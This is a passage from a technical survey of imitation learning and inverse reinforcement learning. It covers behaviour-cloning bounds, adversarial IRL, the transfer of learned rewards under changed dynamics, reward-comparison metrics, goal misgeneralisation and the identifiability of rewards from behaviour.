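H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake, and the table leaves out constant factors. Swamy and colleagues also give examples in which the losses for cloning and for comparing whole runs do grow this fast, so a better optimiser can't remove the difference.

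But the meaning of ε differs between rows. An error of 0.1% is harder to achieve when whole runs are compared, because differences in where the learner ends up count as well as those in its actions. The table therefore doesn't show which method needs the fewest recordings.

### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how many recordings a clone needs and found that the quadratic penalty can disappear if the clone is trained with log loss. This is the negative log-likelihood that most clones already minimise, and it is also used to train language models.

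Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the expert's policy is one of N policies the learner can represent, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. With n complete recordings, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R log(2N/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the task does not appear. With a million possible policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 14% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the reward for each step can be as high as 1, R grows with T, so the loss grows in proportion to T. The standard bound for a clone that just minimises the number of wrong actions is larger by a factor of about T.

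The proof bounds the loss over whole runs instead of single steps. If the clone agrees with the expert throughout a run, it loses nothing, and otherwise it loses at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability that they disagree somewhere in the run. This probability is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because the runs are identical up to the first disagreement.

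Log loss suits this argument because the log-probabilities of the actions add up to the log-probability of the whole run, apart from a dynamics term that is the same for every policy. Minimising log loss therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable, and longer runs do not make it harder to choose among N candidates.

This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result. In the cliff example, a 10% chance of a disagreement gives an expected loss of about 10% of 100, or 10, which is also εT² for an error of 0.1% per step. But Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the number of recordings limits the chance of a mistake in the whole run, however long it is.

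Their assumptions can fail. The learner in the kart game was a linear function of a small image, which probably could not represent a human's steering. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, log N grows with T and the penalty returns, although DAgger can then reduce it. Most practical systems, however, use the same network at every step. An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy: halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If rewards can be as high as 1 per step, the number of recordings needed to copy such an expert can grow with the square of T, even if the learner can query the expert.

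Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that query the expert. If the expert is deterministic and the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then without further assumptions about the policies, no such method can always beat log-loss cloning by more than a constant factor. This holds even if mistakes are easy to correct and the learner knows the dynamics. The researchers still expect queries to help in practice, for example when the learner can't represent the expert's policy.

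Their experiments agree with the theory. They varied the length of the task for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and rescaled the rewards to match. The clone's loss did not grow with length, and it fell slightly for the Atari game. In simple text-generation tests, performance depended little on length, though the pattern was less clear.

The failed humanoid clones do not refute the theorem, because it assumes complete recordings. Ho and Ermon took only about 50 pairs from each run, whereas the expert on their pole-balancing task, for example, kept going for 200 steps. A neural network can also represent very many policies, so cloning may need many recordings even if the number needed does not depend on the task's length.

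### Practice, maps and rewards

Much of the apparent benefit of learning a reward in these experiments could come from access to the environment. GAIL's learner practises in the environment for millions of steps, and its discriminator serves as a reward only during training. The IRL learners in Piot and colleagues' experiments kept a reward, but they also had the exact dynamics. Foster and colleagues cite other work in which knowing the dynamics, or practising without further advice from the expert, reduces the effect of a task's length.

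In a fair test, the policy learner and the reward learner would have the same access to the environment. Ho and Ermon's equivalence implies that both would end up with the expert's policy if recordings were unlimited and the reward could take any form, so the reward would make no difference.

With few recordings, however, assuming a simple form for the reward can help, because it narrows the range of behaviour the learner has to consider. Ho and Ermon let a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching practise as much as GAIL. With four recordings of the hopper, it scored 3,572, as good as the expert, while the clone scored 51. But on the humanoid it never scored much above half of what the expert did, and on a four-legged robot it did worse than random actions, even with 25 recordings. Its reward, a weighted sum of features, was probably too simple to capture what those experts were doing.

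## First tests of learned rewards under changed dynamics (2017–2024)

From 2017, researchers moved on from Piot and colleagues' small random problems and tested learned rewards under changed dynamics with neural networks and simulated robots. These had to be trained in the target environment. Some learned rewards worked under the new dynamics, but others failed, and some could not even be used to train a new agent in the environment where they were learned.

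### A bonus tied to the old roads

If a learner attaches a shaping bonus to an action, the bonus is wrong once the bridge closes, as in the earlier example with a potential of 3 at the bridge. With a potential of 5, taking the bridge road gives a reward of −1 + 5 = 4 and driving on to G gives 9 − 5 = 4, so the bridge route still totals 8. After the closure, each failed attempt to take the bridge road still earns 4, so ten attempts score 40, while the best plan that reaches G scores 30.

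Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the general form of such a reward. With Φ for the potential, it is

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

P holds the transition probabilities of the source environment. In a target with probabilities P′, a harmless shaping term would have to average over P′ instead. The stored reward therefore contains an error of

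γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,a)] Φ(s′)

For the closed bridge, the error is Φ(B) − Φ(S) = 5 for every attempt. It is zero for any action that still leads to the same places with the same probabilities.

How much harm it does depends on the potential at the bridge:

| Potential at the bridge | Best plan under the learned reward after the closure | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Detour at once | 6 |
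| Between 1 and 2.5 | Six failed attempts, then the detour | 0 |
| Above 2.5 | Ten failed attempts | −10 |

### Adversarial IRL

GAIL's discriminator ends up with the same output everywhere once the learner matches the expert, so it is useless as a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator's structure so that a reward would survive. Their method is called adversarial IRL, or AIRL. Its discriminator outputs the probability that a transition came from the expert:

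D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner chooses action a in state s. The program already has this probability, so it only has to learn f. The learner's policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Summed over a run, this is the total of f plus a bonus for random choices, so the learner is solving the soft-optimal expert's problem with f as the reward.

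When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5, as in GAIL, but here that means exp f equals the expert's action probability, π(a|s). So f settles at log π(a|s) instead of vanishing.

Unfortunately, that is Rawat and Rust's extreme case, the reward that makes a soft-optimal learner repeat the old policy in every environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

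The function g scores only the current state, while h is a potential function that can absorb any reward shaping. After training, the learner keeps g and discards h. If the true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and the dynamics meet a further condition, g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each plus a constant.

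### The condition on the dynamics

The theorem also requires every state to be linked to every other. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

To see why, suppose a learned state-only reward differs from the true one by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A state-only reward can't depend on the action, so this term must be the same for every action available in s. All the states that s can lead to must then have the same potential. If the links connect every state, the potential is the same everywhere and the shaping term is a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

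The road map does not meet the condition. Its only fork is at S, which links the bridge, B, to the first point on the detour, D₁, and leaves the other places unlinked. A learner could learn a reward of 4 for each step spent at S and −6 at both B and D₁, with the true values elsewhere. The bridge route then totals 4 − 6 + 10 = 8 and the detour 4 − 6 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 6, the same totals as under the true reward. But when the bridge closes, waiting at S for ten steps gives a total reward of 40, so the learner gets stuck again even though its reward depends only on the state.

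If drivers could stop and wait at any place, the condition would hold. An expert who valued S at 4 a step would wait there, so driving on would rule out the bad reward. Fu and colleagues mention the option of waiting as one way to satisfy their condition, and they say that all of their test environments satisfy it. (The argument also relies on certain outcomes. If two actions lead to the same random mix of places, the choice between them reveals nothing about either place.)

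Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend on the state alone, but this is too strong. A shaping bonus for the state the agent reaches leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, yet it depends on the next state as well as the current one. The claim does hold for rewards that score actions without regard to where they lead, like the one in their counterexample.

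A reward restricted to states cannot directly express the effort or fuel that an action takes. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps actions in the reward and adds a potential based on empowerment, roughly the agent's influence over what happens next. The paper describes the result as transferable, but a reward that scores actions can still have the error in the bridge example unless the potential captures all of the shaping.

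### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The expert went round the left side of a wall, but in the target environment the wall had moved and the only way past was on the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called an "ant" had learned to run forwards. In the target environment, its two front legs were shorter and almost powerless, so it had to find a new gait.

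Each reward-based learner trained a new policy in the target environment. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What the learner carried over | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41 |
| Whole-run discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43 |
| GAIL's policy, unchanged | −29.9 | −59 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 316 |

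In the maze, the state-only reward worked nearly as well as the true reward. With the unrestricted reward, the point mass followed its old path into the wall. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its two hind legs, scoring about halfway between GAIL's policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

The comparison with GAIL favours the learned rewards, because GAIL's policy was not trained in the target environment. But that training alone does not explain the difference, since a policy trained there on the unrestricted reward did no better in the maze than GAIL's. Making the reward depend only on state was not enough either. A discriminator that classified whole runs instead of single transitions failed with and without that restriction, and Fu and colleagues found that it performed poorly even on the original tasks.

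The form of the reward may also have helped. For the simulated robots, Fu and colleagues made g a linear function of the state and used a neural network only for the potential. A linear reward can represent fewer spurious bonuses than a network can, but it needs a state description in which the goal is simple.

The version that transferred sometimes imitated the expert less well in the source environment. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the state-only version scored 892 there, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. A researcher choosing between the two versions by these scores would have picked the unrestricted one, whose reward failed to transfer.

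Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tests with a reinforcement learning method that reuses old experience, and again with a state-only reward. The learner solved the new maze, though its results varied widely between runs, but it failed on the disabled ant. The ant task was feasible, since the same kind of learner averaged 1,089 on it when given the true reward.

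Arnob suggests that the changes to the legs may have favoured the 2018 paper's result. But both studies used the same ant, so this does not explain why one method succeeded and the other failed. Another possible explanation is that Arnob continued training the old policy, which explores little. Results were better and steadier when the maze runs started from places an expert would have reached, which fits this explanation. Arnob concludes only that the question needs tests with more kinds of bodies.

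### Comparing rewards without training a policy

A transfer test can fail because the learned reward is wrong or because the learner failed to optimise it. A success may also be weak evidence that the reward is right. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A until a change makes A unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice.

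Gleave and colleagues proposed to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Their measure, called EPIC, has to ignore differences that never affect the best policy, which are potential shaping (stored by transition) and multiplication by a positive number. To remove shaping, they replace each reward with

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers both R(s,a,s′) and the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. Changes in the potential of s′ cancel too, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

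EPIC is relevant to transfer because its random draws include transitions that can't happen in the source environment. On the road map, one such transition is taking the bridge road and ending up back at S. A learner that stored the bonus of 5 by action assigns that transition a reward of 4, while the true reward is −1, so EPIC detects the error before the bridge closes. If the learner had stored the bonus by transition, the distance would be zero.

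Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the loss in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Planning with the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K grows when the chosen transitions under-represent those that the agent will meet in the target. If any of these are missing, there is no guarantee. The bound is loose. For a map with six places and two actions, K can be as high as 72 even if the comparison covers all transitions equally, and with γ = 0.9 the number multiplying ‖R‖ and the distance is then 11,520. But in experiments the distance predicted how well new policies would do, including in a transfer test modelled on Fu and colleagues'. A reward at a large distance may still work, since in some environments every policy earns the same.

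The measure requires the true reward or a good stand-in for it, so it is mainly a tool for benchmarks. Wulfe and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, that a learned reward network's output may be arbitrary for a transition that never occurred in training, and EPIC counts these outputs too. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to stay closer to transitions that can occur. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), DARD still has to evaluate some combinations of states that are probably impossible.

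Which measure is better depends on the target. If the dynamics will stay roughly the same, arbitrary scores for impossible transitions only add noise. But if the bridge may close, the user needs to check the score for a failed attempt.

### Training a second agent

A learned reward must at least be able to train a new agent in the source environment. Many papers test only the agent that learned alongside the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch and scored that agent by the true reward. Their rewards came from comparisons between pairs of short recordings rather than from demonstrations, but the problem they found also affects IRL.

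On the half-cheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original agent but made the new agent worse. They suggest that a skilled agent produces mostly good recordings, so the reward is learned from few examples of the poor behaviour that every new agent starts with.

The mechanism was clearer in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the network's scores there were almost unconstrained, and some were higher than any score in the inner room. Some new agents pursued these misleading scores and earned almost no actual reward. Averaging five separately trained networks lowered the misleading scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. These environments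 were small. The effect of longer training did not clearly appear in the grids, so the two failures may have different causes.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in rewards learned from demonstrations. They gave a GAIL-style method 100 expert runs on simulated robots, then trained new agents on the final reward in the same environment. The ant's score was negative, and the other robots stopped improving well short of the expert.

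Older IRL methods are less exposed to this because they compute the best policy afresh each time they change the reward. GAIL and AIRL save computation by improving the policy only slightly in each round. The discriminator then needs only to correct the current learner's faults, and it can stop penalizing the faults of earlier ones. Fu and colleagues had noticed the problem and also trained their discriminator on policies from the previous 20 rounds. Sapora and colleagues kept the data from all earlier policies, averaged five discriminators, and occasionally restarted the learner from scratch during training. New agents then did much better, though on some robots they needed a lot of training.

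To reduce that practice, Sapora and colleagues added a shaping bonus, computed from a potential function, to the finished reward. They searched for a good potential by trial and error, testing 64 candidates in each of 300 generations and adjusting the potential towards those that helped a new agent learn fastest. This takes 19,200 partial training runs, so it makes sense only with a simulator that needs little compute.

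Shaping ruined the reward in the bridge example, but it is useful here because the bonus depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. It therefore preserves the best policy in any environment, though it may not speed up learning. If the potential of each place is its value on the open map, the bridge road gives a reward of −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 and the first step of the detour gives −1 + 7 − 8 = −2, so a driver who looks only one step ahead correctly chooses the bridge. When the bridge is closed, a failed attempt to cross gives −1, so the same driver still prefers it to the detour. A driver who plans the whole route takes the detour.

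In practice, the bonus did carry over. Sapora and colleagues replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones and, separately, varied the lengths of the robot's limbs and the range of its joints. In both tests, agents trained on the shaped reward did better than agents trained on the unshaped one, and both did better than clones. The clones' performance fell most with the new bodies. As in the ant test, however, the clones were not trained in the target environment.

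### The right reward and the wrong goal

Retraining in the target environment matters even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs right, past enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

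They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward would have scored the new levels correctly, but the agent acted from a policy trained on the old levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same actions. A correct reward therefore does not transfer the task by itself. Someone has to optimise it again in the target environment, or in training environments varied enough to separate the two goals.

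Counting coins can hide the failure, because a character running to the right often bumps into one. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Some variety in training can be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Learning a reward from demonstrations would still require such variety. On the original levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand wall explain an expert's behaviour equally well. An IRL learner that inferred the wall reward would still run past the coin, however long it was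 retrained on that reward.

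## How much behaviour reveals about the reward (2016–2024)

More recordings of the original levels would not have resolved the ambiguity in CoinRun. Even a learner that knows the expert's exact policy and the dynamics may be unable to determine the reward. Since 2016, researchers have established which aspects of the reward remain unknown in that case and which predictions about new environments depend on them.

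### Optimal and soft-optimal experts

An expert who always takes the best action reveals only that no other action is better, which implies very little about the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the reward can depend on the action, a learner can assign 1 to whatever the expert does in each state and 0 to everything else. The expert's policy is then optimal because it earns the highest possible reward at every step. This is also true in any other environment with the same states and actions, so a learner that plans with this estimate copies the expert's original actions there, as it would under behavioural cloning.

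A soft-optimal expert reveals more because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another, as in Rust's model. On the road map, a soft-optimal driver with σ = 1 takes the bridge 88% of the time, which reveals that the bridge route earns 2 more than the detour, but not how each route's reward is divided among its roads.

### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues proved exactly how much freedom remains. The argument starts from the formula for a soft-optimal expert's choices:

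π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ)

Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s). Q(s,a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Equating the two expressions and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)

So anyone who knew the expert's policy and value function could calculate the reward. But the policy places no restriction on the value function. To see this, pick any numbers v(s), one for each state, and use them in place of V to define a reward. Taking action a is then worth

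r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s)

The soft-optimal value of state s is σ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(worth/σ) over the actions. Here that equals v(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the last term is zero and the value is v(s), as chosen. With γ below 1, the value equations have only one solution, so v is the value function for this reward, and the expert's policy is the soft-optimal one.

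Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy has 400 probabilities, but they must add up to 1 in each state, so only 300 are independent. This leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

Setting all the state values to zero gives the reward log π(a|s) (with σ = 1), which makes a soft-optimal learner repeat the old policy everywhere. Setting them to the expert's true values gives the true reward. Any two rewards that fit the expert's behaviour differ by a potential-shaping term averaged over the source dynamics. Economists reached this result much earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), which studied the kind of choice model that Rust had used for bus engines.

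Restricting the reward to states can make it identifiable from behaviour, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that if each action has only one possible outcome, this holds exactly when the dynamics meet the linking condition from the work on adversarial IRL. When outcomes involve chance, the actions must also differ enough in where they lead.

### What one environment cannot guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered how this ambiguity affects transfer. If only the start state changes, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer, because it has the same optimal policies as the true reward in the source environment. But a complete copy of the expert's policy would also transfer in this case.

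Demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee that the learned reward will transfer if the dynamics or the discount factor may change arbitrarily. The 2024 paper shows that this is true even when the target dynamics are close to the source dynamics.

A changed discount factor shows why. Suppose the learned reward includes the shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is harmless in the source environment. For a learner with the discount factor γ′, the same bonus equals

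[γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless under the new discount factor. The rest is a spurious reward for arriving at s′. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, a potential of 100 at a state adds a reward of 10 for going there. The demonstrations do not limit Φ, so the spurious reward can be arbitrarily large even if the discount factor changes only slightly.

New dynamics cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, while Cao and colleagues use only the current state and action. If a road leads to a village or a farm with equal probability, a driver's choice depends only on the average reward for taking it. A learner could therefore add 100 to the reward for reaching the village and subtract 100 from the reward for reaching the farm without contradicting any demonstration. If the road now leads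 to the village 51% of the time, these changes raise the average by 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 2. With 1,000 in place of 100, they raise it by 20.

These are worst cases. A limit on the size of rewards would limit the error in each action's average reward, and a designer might have good reason to rule out a preference of 1,000 for a village. The successful learner in the adversarial IRL maze restricted the reward to states, so its result is consistent with the theorem. Because observing an expert in a single environment can't guarantee transfer on its own, any guarantee has to come partly from such restrictions on the reward.

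Skalse and Abate write mainly for people who want to learn someone's true preferences. They note that if the aim is only to imitate, it doesn't fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are correct.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Economists call a prediction about a hypothetical reform a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that a counterfactual can be identifiable even when the preferences are not, because all the preferences that fit the data may lead to the same prediction about a particular reform.

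The road map gives simple examples. Compare the true reward with the earlier estimate that stores a potential of 5 at the bridge by action, so that taking the bridge road earns 4. This is the share of soft-optimal drivers who choose the bridge road on their first move:

| Change | True reward | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| A toll of 1 for the bridge road | 73% | 73% |
| Drivers can no longer choose the bridge road | 0% | 0% |
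| The reward for taking the bridge road is halved | 92% | 50% |
| The bridge road leads back to S | 37% | Almost 100% |

The toll adds the same known amount to both rewards, so their difference is still a harmless shaping term. Removing an option also leaves that term intact, because the remaining roads lead where they did before. Halving the reward for one action turns −1 into −0.5 under the true reward but 4 into 2 under the estimate, which removes half the bonus at the bridge and none of the matching penalty on the next road. When the road leads back to S, the driver keeps the whole bonus, as before. (Even under the true reward, many drivers try the closed road once, because an attempt costs only 1 and their choices are fairly random.)

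Whether the rewards that fit the observed behaviour give the same prediction therefore depends on how the bridge closes. If a barrier keeps drivers off the road, they all give the right one. If drivers can still take the road and have to turn back, the rewards give different predictions.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues analyse a broad class of such reforms, including non-additive changes in payoffs and changes in the available choices. They apply their results to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land, and find in both cases that some predictions are identifiable and others are not. An earlier version with the same title (Scott, Souza-Rodrigues and Kalouptsidi, 2016) had already given necessary and sufficient conditions that are easy to check.

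Economists often select a single reward function by setting the reward for one action to zero in every state. This convention affects predictions about a reform unless all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour give the same prediction.

Another option is to report a range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate the tightest bounds that the data and assumptions allow. With no limit on the potential at the bridge, the prediction for a road that leads back to S could be anything from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. If other evidence put the potential between 0 and 0.5, the range would shrink to 37–59%.

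### Watching the expert in a second environment

Now suppose that experts with the same reward act in two environments, which may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both. The formula for r(s,a) must give the same answer in each:

σ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a)v₁(s′) = σ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a)v₂(s′)

The learner knows everything here except the two value functions, v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations for 2n unknown numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Their definition of "enough" is hard to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix:

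rank [ I − γ₁P₁ₐ   I − γ₂P₂ₐ ] = 2n − 1

Here P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, I is the identity matrix, and the full matrix stacks one such block for every action. The rank is the number of independent equations. It is always below 2n, because adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions but neither policy. The condition therefore requires the equations to determine everything except that constant.

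Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also tested the algorithm on a grid of 100 cells, where an expert's moves had a random component of 40% in one environment and 20% in the other, and it recovered the true reward up to a constant. On the same grid, two experts with different discount factors were enough to recover it, even with identical dynamics. These simulated experts followed the assumed choice formula, so the tests confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence of how well the method would work with real people.

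When the dynamics are estimated, a tiny error in a transition probability can make two dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which the estimated matrix must pass by a margin that grows with the possible error. They also suggest that one expert could provide both sets of observations if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts.

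The closed bridge is such a change. The estimate with a potential of 5 predicts that the expert will keep trying to cross, so it must be wrong if the expert takes the detour at once. If the expert is optimal, taking the detour shows only that the potential at the bridge is at most 1, because any smaller potential would lead to the same choice. If the expert is soft-optimal, its choices determine the exact potential. Trying the closed road first 37% of the time would imply a potential of 0, while 59% would imply 0.5.

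Even so, the two maps together do not identify the whole reward. In a never-ending version of the task, the six places would give 12 unknown values, so the learner would need 11 independent equations. It has only seven: two for the choices at S and one for each of the other places. The learner still cannot determine how the detour's reward is divided among its roads.

### The right plan without the whole reward

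The missing information may not matter. Any reward that fits the driver's behaviour on both the open and the closed map must give the bridge and S the same potential, so it cannot include a bonus for getting from one to the other. The learner can therefore also plan correctly for a bridge that lets drivers across on only half of their attempts. But if a landslide sent drivers from the detour back to S, the unknown rewards along the detour would matter.

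Rolland and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. Rewards that fit the experts in two environments are guaranteed to work in a third if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits both experts leads to a worse policy in the third environment. The test also uses matrix ranks, so a designer who knows the target dynamics can run it before the learner acts.

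Behaviour can't reveal preferences about parts of the environment that no one controls. For example, a driver may enjoy sunshine, but no choice of road changes the weather, so the driver's choices don't show this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the environment includes such a variable, observing more experts is never enough to identify the full reward. The missing preference doesn't affect planning, because no action can help satisfy it.

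They demonstrated this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. After observing four experts under different wind patterns, the learner gained nothing from observing a fifth. The reward function it had learned was still wrong, but planning with that function gave an optimal policy for a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The learner could still predict the firm's behaviour when productivity shocks were far larger than in either environment it had seen.

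Knowing the form of the reward helped even more. When Rolland and colleagues told the learner that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the learner identified the reward exactly. Like Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, this approach depends on the designer choosing the right features.

### Choosing what the expert faces

An experimenter can design environments in which an expert's behaviour reveals more about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who builds mazes for a mouse. They assume that the expert acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state.

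Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish between two kinds of ambiguity. In "representational" ambiguity, the rewards differ only in their units. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so there is no need to tell them apart. In "experimental" ambiguity, the rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in those observed so far. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to a place x, and some of these paths pass through y. The mouse may also like y, and a maze in which x is 11 steps away and y only 4 can reveal this.

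If the experimenter can create any dynamics at all, Amin and Singh need very few environments:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert choose, in each pair, between staying and moving to the other state. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until only the best one is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying and a lottery that leads to either the worst state or the best.
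3. Adjust the odds of each lottery by binary search until the expert is indifferent. The odds then show where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

Because one environment can test many states at once, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 environments are enough. Amin and Singh acknowledge that this would require exceptional control over the environment, since the lotteries must be able to send the expert from any state straight to the best or worst one.

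They propose a greedy rule for an experimenter choosing from a fixed set of environments. At each step, the experimenter chooses the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the expert's response were the least informative possible. The rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best strategy to guarantee nearly as much information.

One experiment tested repeated observation on 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best choice of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in the reward of some cell, which is far too large to distinguish a reward of 1 from no reward.

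### Learning from corrections

In most applications, the learner can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues studied a learner that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking a car. The person also has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks and might penalise boxing in the neighbours. The learner knows the dynamics of each task and tries to maximise the sum of the two rewards.

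A learner that can choose the tasks can find the unknown reward from a few demonstrations. It sets up an environment where the person can stay in the current state or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. It adds a known reward to each state and checks whether the person stays. If the person stays despite an added penalty of 0.5, the unknown reward for that state must be at least 0.5. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, a binary search on all the states at once finds them to within 0.1 after four demonstrations, however many states there are. Each demonstration shows the person's behaviour from every starting state, so it contains much more than one recorded run.

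The harder case lets an adversary choose the tasks. For each one, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The learner keeps track of the possible rewards as follows:

1. Enclose all the rewards that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each unknown number.
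2. Plan with the reward at its centre.
3. After a mistake, discard the half of the ellipsoid that contradicts the demonstration, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around the other half.

Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion. The volume can't shrink forever, because a small region around the true reward always survives. With d unknown numbers, the learner therefore makes at most

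2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, even if the tasks continue indefinitely. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), so some dependence on d is unavoidable when an adversary sets the tasks. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, and the number of states doesn't matter.

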